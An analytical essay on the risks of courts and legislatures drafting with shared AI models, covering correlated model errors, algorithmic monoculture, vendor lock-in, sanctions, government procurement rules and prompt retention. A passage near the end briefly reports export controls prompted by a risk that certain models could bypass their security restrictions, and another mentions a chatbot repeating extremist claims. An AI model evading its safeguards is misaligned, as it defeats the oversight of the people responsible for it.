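Suppose judges in 100 courtrooms must apply the same new statute, and each judge's drafting tool has a 5% chance of misreading it. The tools' errors could be independent. But if every courtroom uses the same model, either all 100 judges get a correct reading or all 100 get a misreading.

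| | Independent errors | One shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of courts that get it wrong | 5 | 5 |
| Chance that no court gets it wrong | 0.6% | 95% |
| Chance that all 100 get it wrong | Effectively zero | 5% |

Suppose 100 courts draft with AI models that each have a 5% chance of misreading a particular statute. If the courts use different models that err independently, about five courts will misread it, and a lawyer who loses in one of them can cite the roughly 95 rulings that go the other way. If the courts all use the same model, the average number of errors is the same and it is far more likely that no court misreads the statute, but there is a 5% chance that all 100 do. The lawyer then has no contrary ruling to cite, and the agreement of 100 courts looks like strong evidence that they are right.

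A shared model could leave more errors uncorrected even if it makes fewer errors than judges working without it. Suppose those judges would each misread a statute 8% of the time, independently, and the resulting conflicts lead higher courts to correct three-quarters of the errors. On average, two courts in 100 stay wrong. If the shared model misreads the statute only 5% of the time, but nobody notices because no court disagrees, an average of five in 100 stay wrong. The model leaves fewer errors only if people catch more than 60% of its errors in some other way, such as by reading the statute.

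Real courts would fall somewhere between the two versions, because clerks word their prompts differently and upload different files. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated in rough numerical estimates. The correlation was 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Estimating quantities is very different from reading statutes, but the result suggests that asking the same model again adds very little as a second opinion.

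### An appeal court with the trial court's model

The same reasoning applies to two courts in sequence. Let $p$ be the chance that each court's model misreads a point of law, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two models' errors. The chance that both err is

$$P(\text{both err}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

The first term is the chance of a coincidence between unrelated models, and the second is what the correlation adds. Dividing by $p$ gives the figure that matters most to someone appealing against a mistake, which is the chance that the appeal court's model repeats it. With $p$ at 5%:

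| Correlation of errors ($\rho$) | Chance that both models err | Chance that the second errs if the first has |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% |

If the trial and appeal courts used unrelated models, the appeal court's draft would correct 95% of the trial court's misreadings. If the models' errors had a correlation of 0.5, it would correct fewer than half, and if both courts used the same model in the same way, it would correct none.

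People would still catch some of these errors. An appellant's lawyer usually says what the trial court got wrong, so the appeal court's model gets a different prompt from the trial court's. American appeal courts also decide most questions of law afresh. But they defer to trial courts on findings of fact, so an error in a model's summary of the evidence may get little scrutiny on appeal, whichever model the appeal court uses. Many losing parties never appeal, and some of those who do will have written their briefs with the same model.

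A shared misreading of a statute also becomes harder to correct once an appeal court adopts it. The trial courts below must then follow it, and a lawyer who points to the statute's plain words has to argue against precedent as well as the model's reading.

### The theory of algorithmic monoculture

Researchers call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop that one disease can wipe out. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that it can do harm even without such a disaster. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or use a vendor's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for both. The firms choose in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked remaining candidate.

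Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions, there is always a more accurate algorithm that two competing firms would both rationally choose, even though they would hire better people on average if neither used it. The first condition is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice is better on average than its second. The second is that the firm hiring second does better when its rival's ranking is less accurate.

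The firm that hires second bears the loss. If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice, from the same ranking whose mistakes have already affected the first hire. The second firm's own evaluator would have judged the candidates independently and might have spotted someone the algorithm underrated.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to courts, because a court that reads a statute correctly doesn't leave the next court with the second-best reading. But a choice that is sensible for each buyer can still be bad for the whole system. Every court in the example would be right to prefer the tool's 5% error rate to its own 8%, yet the courts together could end up with more lasting errors.

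Raghavan has since become less worried. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), he and the philosopher Brian Hedden conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose. They reject the common objection that a shared hiring algorithm shuts more people out of work. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people are left without work whether firms use one algorithm or fifty. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also found no serious risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it modelled.

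That argument is weaker for courts, which have no fixed number of wins to grant. If a shared model gets one defence to eviction wrong, tenants who rely on that defence may lose in every courtroom, and no other tenants win in their place. Hedden and Raghavan accept that exclusion would rise if every firm hired anyone above a set score, which is closer to how a legal test works.

They take more seriously the objection that relying on one algorithm wastes information. Several different algorithms can together pick up what any one of them misses, provided each is about as accurate as the shared one. They argue that a single system combining them all could do at least as well, but it is unclear whether anyone could build one in practice. How much a court would gain from either arrangement depends on how different the available models are.

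### How often different developers' models make the same mistake

Models from different companies often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had guessed at random. Models from the same company agreed on errors slightly more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

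Models also tend to make the same mistakes on legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%, while a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%. Models that gave similar answers tended to be similar in ability, regardless of which company made them. The answers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 were more similar to Gemini's than to those from Claude Sonnet 4.5, another Anthropic model.

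The Colombian test also shows that a second model is more useful for flagging possible errors than for deciding which answer is right. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so there were only five on which no other model would have disagreed with a wrong answer. But the models split on two-thirds of the questions, so most questions would have been flagged. The models also had no search tools, and a few of the hardest questions depended on documents that they had not seen but that a court's product would normally supply.

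A more recent study, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), provides values of $\rho$ for the formula from a test in which models picked the better of two answers to a prompt. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. When one of them erred, another erred 64% of the time, 7.7 times as often as independent models would. By a standard formula, the three together provided as much independent information as 1.4 models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found similarly that nine models provided about as much independent information as 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

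Across all the leading models Hossain and colleagues tested, pairs from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, and pairs of Google models had 0.40. With $p$ at 5%, a correlation of 0.42 means that the second model would repeat about 45% of the first one's errors. A court that checks its drafts with another company's model would catch a little over half of the errors it would miss by reusing the same model. But in this test, a different model from the same company would have done about as well.

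The correlation was only 0.07 between the leading models and small open-weight ones, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can run a copy. But the open-weight models in this test were wrong about 34% of the time, and they were independent mostly because they were less accurate. At that error rate, an open-weight model used as a checker would miss about 48% of a leading model's errors and wrongly object to nearly a third of all drafts. A mixed group can still help when several models vote. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives an example in which a varied set with an average accuracy of 72% answers correctly where a set averaging 81% fails, because nearly all the stronger models share an error.

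None of these studies examined bench memos or amendments, and their results vary with the task. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared models' deviations on 62 tasks and found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, but an average of 0.90 among a group of other models. A court that added a second vendor might therefore gain a great deal or almost nothing, depending on which two models it used.

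Researchers also disagree about what the correlations mean. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed earlier data, including the 71 models' answers, and allowed for some questions being harder than others. Much of the apparent correlation vanished, and some of it turned slightly negative. But they could not settle whether the models were independent, because if the models in a sample are all alike, the questions they all miss will look hard.

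This dispute doesn't affect the appeal court's calculation, because two models that fail on the same hard question both fail, whatever the reason. It matters more for choosing a remedy. If the question is hard only for language models, a human clerk is the better check. If it is hard for everyone, the clerk may miss it too, and a second model is no worse a check than a second clerk. Hossain and colleagues found some evidence that leading models have blind spots of their own. The correlation among leading models barely changed after adjusting for how hard each question was for small open-weight models, though it fell to 0.28 after adjusting for how hard the question was for other leading models.

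Human errors are also correlated. Law clerks, for example, attend the same schools and use the same research databases. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors, compared with 0.77 for models from three developers on the same kind of task. Those models are now old, and forecasting differs from legal work. But if the gap is anywhere near as large in law, replacing clerks with models would remove more variety than switching vendors would.

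### What happened when courts shared a software company

Courts already have some experience of sharing a supplier. Tyler Technologies sells software that handles electronic filing, court calendars, payments and case records. It has customers in 28 US states, according to its *Let Our Experience Lead to Your Success*. In *We're Gathering Court System Contracts in the Largest States*, Lissner and MacArthur (2024) report hearing that software vendors have "enormous power to make (or break)" the systems that litigants and court staff use. The two were researching court filing systems for the nonprofit Free Law Project.

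Todd Venook studied Tyler in *Enterprise Justice*, a Yale Law Journal article. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, he describes the company as the hub of a wheel whose spokes are its contracts with individual courts. Policies spread from court to court through those contracts, so state courts' policies have converged. American states are supposed to learn from each other's experiments, and Venook argues that they lose this benefit when they all contract with one provider. They become alike without "concomitant shared oversight or purposeful unity".

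An AI drafting vendor could have the same effect on the text of rulings. If Learned Hand gave all its customers one template for summary judgment motions, courts in ten states might start to organise their analysis the same way, even though no judicial council had decided that they should.

The comparison has limits. Venook's finding concerns court policies and does not show that judges who share filing software decide cases alike. Tyler's best-known failure also wasn't an error shared across its customers. In a lawsuit from Shelby County, Tennessee, people said they had stayed in jail past their release dates because Tyler botched the installation of its software there, and a federal judge let the claim against the company go ahead. Unlike a bad installation in one county, a bad model update could reach every customer on the same day.

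*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) found that programmers who used AI kept their variety in the choices they made themselves but converged on common defaults in the choices they left to the model. Legal texts may likewise converge first in the details that drafters leave to the model. A legislative aide will usually tell the model what a bill should do and let it fill in the definitions, the effective date or the wording of an exemption. If aides in 30 states do this with the same model, their states could pass 30 different policies with the same flaw in the definitions. A state that checked its law against its neighbours' would find the same definitions there, so the comparison might not reveal the flaw.

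### The case for uniformity

Disagreement between courts also causes harm. Two tenants with the same lease and facts should get the same answer, and it is unjust for one to lose because of which courtroom the clerk assigned, even if the average error rate is low. In the invented example, using independent tools meant that about five courts would treat people differently from the other 95, whereas the shared model treated everyone alike.

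Shared systems are also easier to inspect. Hedden and Raghavan point out that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when outcomes depend on a single algorithm. A court system could run 1,000 eviction files through one model twice, changing only the tenants' names, and see whether the drafts differed. If its judges used 20 tools, it would have to repeat the test for each one.

Correcting a shared model only affects new drafts. If a lawyer discovers that the model misreads a statute, the vendor can fix it for 100 courts at once, whereas unrelated errors may each need their own appeal. But if each of those courts had already issued 20 orders based on the misreading, all 2,000 orders would stay in force until somebody found and reopened them. Finding them requires records of which orders the model helped to write, and a vendor willing to tell its customers about the fault.

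Reformers of court technology often want more uniformity. Tennessee's counties use several case management systems, and in *Connecting Tennessee's Courts* (2026), ThinkTennessee expects the state's new court technology to improve coordination and give judges and the public more reliable information about the courts. The Jotwell reviewer, who works on a Stanford project to standardise court filing, similarly argues that what Venook sees as worrying sameness may be useful standardisation, and that some state experiments fail.

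Courts can follow a common standard without all using the same vendor. Texas chose three companies, including Tyler, to support a uniform case management system for its smaller counties, according to the State Bar of Texas. Courts could likewise agree on how to lay out an order or what a bench memo must cover, and still draft with different models.

The case for uniformity is stronger than the case for variety when the right answer is settled and easy to check, as with filing deadlines, fee calculations and standard forms. Variety in these tasks produces mistakes without teaching anyone anything. A court still has to test the shared tool against the actual rule, because agreement with other courts that use the same tool isn't evidence that its answer is correct.

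The argument for variety is stronger when the law is unsettled or the facts need judgment. If a new statute has two plausible readings, an appeal court benefits from seeing some trial judges adopt each one and explain why. A shared model would probably give most of them the same reading first. The law would then look settled before anyone had argued the other side, and the appeal court might never learn that another reading was plausible. Appeal courts eventually impose one reading on everyone too, but they publish their reasons, and the losing party has had a chance to answer them.

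## How prices, sanctions and executive pressure can affect access

A court or legislature can lose access to its drafting model, or have to pay far more for it, for reasons unrelated to the quality of the drafts. The vendor may end a discount, or a government may forbid the vendor to serve a particular judge. The damage depends on how easily the office can switch to an alternative.

### Claude for one dollar

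In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for the US executive branch, arranged for Anthropic to offer Claude to all three branches of the federal government for $1. The offer lasted up to a year and included technical help with building Claude into daily work. Executive agencies could order it immediately, but GSA said Congress and the judiciary had to approve it first and then buy it through their own contracts.

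It is not publicly known whether either branch took up the offer. When the Senate approved three other chatbots in March 2026, it was unclear whether Congress was getting any of the cheap federal deals, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*. House spending records show that at least some offices paid ordinary prices for Claude, though perhaps before the offer began. Only one of the 112 federal judges who answered the December 2025 survey had used Claude for judicial work, which suggests the offer had made little difference in the courts by then.

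Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had made similar cheap offers, all due to expire on September 30, 2026. OpenAI then agreed to charge governments half price for what they use (Will, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*, 2026). Anthropic extended its $1 price for a month, then replaced it with a 40% discount (FedScoop, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, 2026). Google extended its offer again in November (Will, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*, 2026).

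| Developer | First price | Terms after the first deal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | 50% off usage until the end of 2028, no minimum |
| Anthropic | $1 (per agency according to GSA, per user according to FedScoop) | 40% off usage, no minimum |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | Offer extended twice |

Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) extends the new discount to state and local governments, which may include state courts, but does not mention Congress or the federal courts.

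Under the new terms, OpenAI and Anthropic charge by the token, a word or piece of a word that the model reads or writes, so a court's bill would rise with the length of its case files. Reading a 2,000-page record would cost about 40 times as much as a 50-page motion. The research firm Gartner warns that such costs are hard to predict because vendors do not explain clearly how they count and bill tokens, FedScoop reports. A chambers running out of money in the last month of the budget year might upload only part of a record, and the memo would leave out whatever was in the rest.

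Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement at George Washington University, thinks the introductory prices have already weakened the government's position. In FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026), she argues that the real costs come later, once agencies rely on the product and have less power to negotiate. Federal purchasing regulations include a warning about very low opening prices for this reason. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) compares the AI deals to the "free" security upgrade that Microsoft offered federal customers in the early 2020s. Laura Stanton, a senior GSA official, replies that the government loses bargaining power when each agency negotiates separately, and that central deals restore it.

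The renewals so far are milder than Tillipman's warning might suggest. OpenAI and Anthropic both kept large discounts, and neither requires a minimum purchase, so an agency can leave without penalty. But a percentage discount does not cap the price, so a developer can raise the customer's bill by raising its list price unless the contract prevents it.

### What it costs to move

A customer that is free to leave may still stay because moving is expensive. Suppose a rival charges $R$ a year, moving costs $S$ once, and the court plans $T$ years ahead. The most that the current vendor can charge each year before moving becomes cheaper is

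$$P = R + \frac{S}{T}$$

Suppose 50 people at a court use a drafting tool, and each would need 20 hours to learn a new one and rebuild templates. At $50 an hour, switching would cost $50,000. If a rival charges $25,000 a year for an equally good product and the court compares costs over two years, the current vendor can charge up to $50,000 a year, twice the rival's price, before switching would save the court money. These figures are invented and leave out the cost of testing the new tool on the court's own cases, which might be the largest expense.

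Some congressional aides have already made it harder for themselves to switch to another company's AI. The Washington Post reports that one Republican aide exported years of contacts and text messages into a personal Claude account and had it build a database of every reporter he had dealt with. Claude also runs his office's communications budget. A Democratic aide's office has been exploring how to feed its member's past statements to an AI so that it can write in the member's voice. These aides could cancel a subscription quickly, but they would have to rebuild what they had made with it. Tillipman calls this behavioural lock-in, and says that most people stay with what they have because it is "such a pain to migrate".

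Existing office software also affects the choice. The House bought Copilot partly because it already used Microsoft products, and officials thought it safer to keep congressional work inside one system. In the Senate, every employee can use Copilot free. The Senate also offers each employee one free licence for either Gemini or ChatGPT, according to the memo that 404 Media published. An aide who accepts it has tools from two companies, which is some protection against dependence on either, although Copilot is easier to reach because it appears beside documents in Word and Excel.

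A small legislature may depend on AI without depending on any particular vendor. Amber Hulse, a state senator in South Dakota, where lawmakers have no full-time staff, told the Post that she uses AI for almost everything, including speeches and legislation. She could probably switch chatbots in an afternoon, but if she had to stop using AI altogether, she would have nobody to take over the work.

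### The International Criminal Court and Microsoft

The International Criminal Court, which tries people accused of war crimes and other grave offences, has had to plan for losing an American vendor, though of office software rather than an AI model that drafts rulings. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

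Microsoft disputes that it cut off a sanctioned official at the International Criminal Court. Its president, Brad Smith, told reporters that the company had not stopped serving the court, according to JusticeInfo's *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*. But heise's *International Criminal Court Kicks Out Microsoft* states as fact that Microsoft blocked the official's account. Smith's statement covers services to the court as a whole, so it does not explain how the official lost his email.

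By the end of 2025 the United States had sanctioned 11 officials of the International Criminal Court, including eight judges. American companies may not provide them with financial, material or technological services, and violations carry penalties of up to 20 years in prison, a $1 million fine or both. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft therefore could not lawfully supply a sanctioned judge with a drafting tool, and switching to another American vendor would not help. Companies may also withdraw more services than the law requires, because the terms of the sanctions are broad and the penalties severe.

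The court has kept working. Benjamin Thorne, a legal scholar at the University of Reading who researches its use of technology, told JusticeInfo that the sanctions slowed the prosecutor's office at first but have not stopped investigations. Staff reportedly backed up evidence in case Microsoft had to withdraw. In September 2025, Trump was reportedly considering sanctions against the whole court, which Thorne expects would "bring things to a halt".

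In October 2025 the ICC confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government. Heise reports that the change covers about 1,800 workstations. The court will still depend on American technology. In 2026 it was still working with Microsoft, and it was unclear how far the move had progressed. The prosecutor's office also uses evidence systems from two other American companies, one under a five-year contract worth $2.5 million.

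Court staff can copy evidence and emails to another system before a vendor leaves, but they cannot copy a commercial model that runs only on the developer's or a cloud host's computers. A court that drafted with such a model would lose it when the vendor left, a weakness that the ICC did not have. Pakistan's JudgeGPT, which runs on OpenAI's models, would be exposed to this risk if American policy towards Pakistan changed, although nothing suggests that such a change is planned.

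### Anthropic's dispute with the Trump administration

American courts are unlikely to face sanctions from their own government, but they could be affected by its disputes with a vendor. In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about military use of Claude. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose.

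Trump accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the government and banned government use of its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, and agencies began to stop using Claude, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026).

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal designations. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech. She wrote that the Pentagon could choose another vendor, but that the broad measures against Anthropic were "illegal and baseless". In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, as Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The 2–1 decision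 supports restrictions on using Claude in the military and in contractors' Pentagon work. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

The ban did not last in the rest of the executive branch. GSA announced Anthropic's new discount in October, a month after the appeals ruling, and Anthropic says use of Claude in civilian agencies has grown about twentyfold in a year.

The dispute does not seem to have interrupted the House's use of Claude. House staff could use it in March 2026, according to The New York Times' *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*, and Anna Paulina Luna's aide was using it that summer. The Senate approved Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT in March, but not Claude. The dispute may have played a part, since the Senate acted soon after the president's ban, but nobody has shown that it did, and the memo gives no reason for the omission. The Senate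 may also have kept to companies it already permitted. Its 2023 list of chatbots, made long before the dispute, included only products from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. The Post reports that the two chambers still differed in August.

There are no reports of a court losing access to Claude because of the dispute about weapons, but it could happen through a vendor. A legal software company that also sold to the Pentagon would have to keep Claude out of its defence work. The company might find it simpler to replace Claude with another model in every product, including the one it sells to courts.

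A second dispute that summer began in June, when the administration used export controls to restrict Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a risk that they could bypass their security restrictions. It lifted the export restrictions after a few weeks, as ABC News reported in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Buying from several developers would help far more in a case like this than at the ICC, because the export restrictions did not apply to Google's or OpenAI's models.

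### What the executive will buy

Executive purchasing rules can influence the tools other branches use without cutting off access. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that tells executive agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The models should answer factual questions truthfully, and developers should not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts and to collect documents from vendors about how the models work.

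The administration argues that some models already distort facts to promote diversity, equity and inclusion. *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship* (Office of Rep. Harriet Hageman, 2026) repeats the order's finding that models suppress accurate historical information for this purpose. Governments and judges have good reason to want accurate tools. Decker's results on AI-written congressional speeches offer some tentative support for the concern about progressive slant.

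The order does not bind Congress or the courts. Whether it affects their drafts depends on how developers comply. A developer could write a special system prompt for its government product, which would not affect a legal tool that runs on the same model. It could also change the model in post-training, which would give every customer the changed version. The executive has far more bargaining power than the other branches. GSA says its AI deals cover about 3.5 million federal employees, while the Los Angeles pilot serves six judges and their research attorneys. So far, there is no public evidence that the order has changed what a model writes for a court or legislature.

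A purchasing rule that GSA proposed in June 2026 would go further. It drew more than 75 comments, many of them hostile, according to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026). A contractors' group objected that companies that only operate someone else's model cannot guarantee its neutrality. Palantir urged GSA to withdraw the rule, and companies complained that "unbiased AI principles" was too vague. Nvidia warned that the rule would shut out open-weight models, because their publishers may have no government contract and could not meet its conditions. If vendors dropped those models, courts would have fewer ways to avoid depending on one company.

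The contractors have a good point about companies like Learned Hand, which cannot retrain the models they buy, but it is a much weaker defence for OpenAI or Anthropic, which can retrain theirs. The more serious objection is that an administration with political aims would decide what counts as neutral. The executive branch is also a party to many of the cases federal judges decide. A judge reviewing one of the president's orders might get a bench memo from a model whose developer needs the administration to consider the model unbiased. The developer would have a reason to soften the model's criticism of the order, even if nobody in government asked.

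Hageman, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Preventing AI Censorship Act in June 2026. It would let citizens sue federal employees who coerce or encourage an AI provider to alter answers, training data or access because of someone's viewpoint. Her office says the Biden administration worked with social media companies to suppress lawful speech, and that officials could do the same more effectively through AI. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

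The bill may conflict with the order that Hageman's office cites to support it. An official who told a vendor that its model was too progressive to buy might be encouraging the vendor to change answers because of their viewpoint, which the bill forbids. Supporters could reply that a demand for neutrality favours no viewpoint, but that is true only where people agree on what is neutral. The word "encourage" could also deter useful complaints. An official who reported that a chatbot was repeating extremist claims, as Grok did in 2025, might fear a lawsuit. A litigant who lost because of a slanted bench memo would probably never learn that an official had asked for the slant, so the right to sue would be of little use.

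## Confidential prompts and vendors with a stake in the outcome

Parties to a lawsuit are not supposed to know which way a judge is leaning before the ruling, but a prompt can reveal this. If a clerk asks a model to strengthen the part of a draft that denies a motion to dismiss, the request shows the likely result. If the judge asks for the best answer to an argument she finds troubling, it shows a doubt that may never appear in her opinion. Legal research services have long held some information of this kind, but a search for "unconscionable lease terms" shows only the topic, while a prompt often includes the tentative answer and the reasons for it.

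Legislative prompts can be just as sensitive. An aide who asks for two versions of an amendment, one to propose and one to accept if talks stall, has written down the member's negotiating position. The Washington Post reports that one congressional subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and help write the questions. A company due to testify would benefit from seeing those questions early.

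### What happens to a prompt

The company that runs a model may keep prompts to let users return to a conversation, to look for misuse, to inform later answers, or to train new models. Switching off training affects only the last of these. ChatGPT, for example, has separate settings for memory and training. A "temporary" chat stays out of the user's history and isn't used for training, but it can still draw on existing memories unless the user turns that off, and OpenAI may keep a copy for 30 days for safety purposes.

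The table compares the main terms in OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and its business documents with those in Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and its commercial counterpart, *How long do you store my organization’s data?*

| Service | Does the developer train on it? | How long the developer normally keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal account | User decides | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days |
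| Claude, personal account | User decides | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days; up to five years in training systems if the user allows training |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Not by default | Indefinitely, unless the customer sets a limit of 90 days or more |
| Claude for Work and Enterprise | Only with permission | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days; Enterprise customers can set their own period |
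| OpenAI API | Not by default | Up to 30 days in misuse logs; some features store data until the customer deletes it |
| Anthropic API | Only with permission | Up to 30 days; at least 30 days by default for the most capable models |

Both companies keep data for longer when the law requires it or when they suspect misuse. If Anthropic's software flags a conversation as breaking the company's usage policy, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. Criminal courts may have conversations flagged more often than most customers, because a clerk summarising the evidence in a bomb-making case has to describe how to make a bomb. Anthropic also keeps the data attached to user feedback for five years, so if a clerk clicks "thumbs down" on a bad memo, the company may keep the material in it for longer. OpenAI retains any uploaded image that its software flags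 as possible child sexual abuse material so that staff can review it, even under a zero-retention contract.

With 30-day retention, a chambers that sends 40 prompts each working day would have about 860 of them stored on the developer's systems at any time. These would be its most recent prompts, many of them about cases the judge had not yet decided.

Government versions mainly add security. Anthropic runs Claude for Government in an environment that meets FedRAMP High, a demanding federal standard for cloud security. The standard helps keep intruders out, but it doesn't by itself determine how long a developer may keep prompts or how it may use them. A purchasing rule GSA proposed in June 2026 would prohibit contractors from using government data for training or commercial purposes, according to PubKGroup, a publisher on government contracting. The rule was still a proposal when Pullin,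 Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) described it in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. Congress and the courts sign their own contracts, so they would have to negotiate similar protection themselves.

Developers can also change these terms. In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping prompts to its most capable models, starting with Claude Fable 5, for at least 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies the rule wherever the company offers those models, including through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. A legal software vendor that upgraded to Fable 5 that month could therefore have changed how long Anthropic kept a court's prompts, as well as the quality of the drafts.

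Anthropic had a serious reason for requiring data retention. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that sophisticated misuse may show up only across many sessions and accounts. But banks, hospitals and law firms objected. In September the company offered eligible customers a temporary exemption while it built a system that stores the data on the customer's side, as Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Anthropic can withdraw the exemption. Large customers forced the company to offer it, and a single county court would have had little chance of doing so.

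A customer's own staff can sometimes read its users' prompts. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, reports that in May 2026 OpenAI revised its enterprise privacy terms to let workspace administrators view, export and delete users' conversations. Such access is normal in a company, but a judge's deliberations are confidential even from the court's own administrators. If a court system bought one workspace for all its judges, its technology staff might be able to read drafts from every chambers.

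### The preservation order against OpenAI

A court order can override a developer's promise to delete data. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft, arguing that OpenAI infringed their copyrights by training its models on their articles. The publishers wanted evidence of what ChatGPT had produced, and in May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data", as quoted in OpenAI's objection in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025). *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Duane Morris, treats the orders as a sign of how courts will balance AI evidence against privacy.

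The order covered personal ChatGPT accounts, the small-business plan then called Team, and ordinary API customers, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). It applied even to chats that users had deleted. It exempted ChatGPT Enterprise, the education version and API customers with zero-retention contracts. If a judge had used ChatGPT on a personal account that summer and then deleted the conversation, OpenAI would still have had to keep a copy. The law school intern who used ChatGPT for Judge Neals's opinion of June 30 probably did so in the same period, and the order would have covered those prompts too if the intern's account was not exempt.

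OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on September 26, 2025. When the company announced this in October, it still held some user data from April to September. It said only a small, audited legal and security team could see that data, and only to meet legal obligations.

The court also ordered OpenAI to give its opponents ChatGPT conversations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reported that in November 2025 the company was fighting a demand for 20 million conversations, randomly sampled from December 2022 to November 2024. The demand did not affect business or API customers. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026 (Gross, *Delete Doesn't Mean Deleted. Just Ask OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI was to remove identifying details first, but a prompt about an unusual case could identify the case, and perhaps the judge, without naming anyone.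 There is no public sign that the sample included a judge's or legislator's work.

Prosecutors can also demand a user's records from a vendor, sometimes without the user finding out. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in December 2024 that leak investigators had obtained communications records of two members of Congress and 43 congressional staffers. Those records showed who had contacted whom but not what they wrote, whereas chatbot logs would include what users typed. Members could argue that the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects their legislative work, but only if they knew about the demand.

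### When the developer is a party

Courts that use AI also hear cases against the companies that make it. In the copyright case, a New York judge who drafts with ChatGPT or Copilot would be using a defendant's product. In a separate case, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in Northern California on September 18, 2026. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, making paid subscriptions less valuable. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the alleged agreement took shape largely on September 12. That day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown, and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed.

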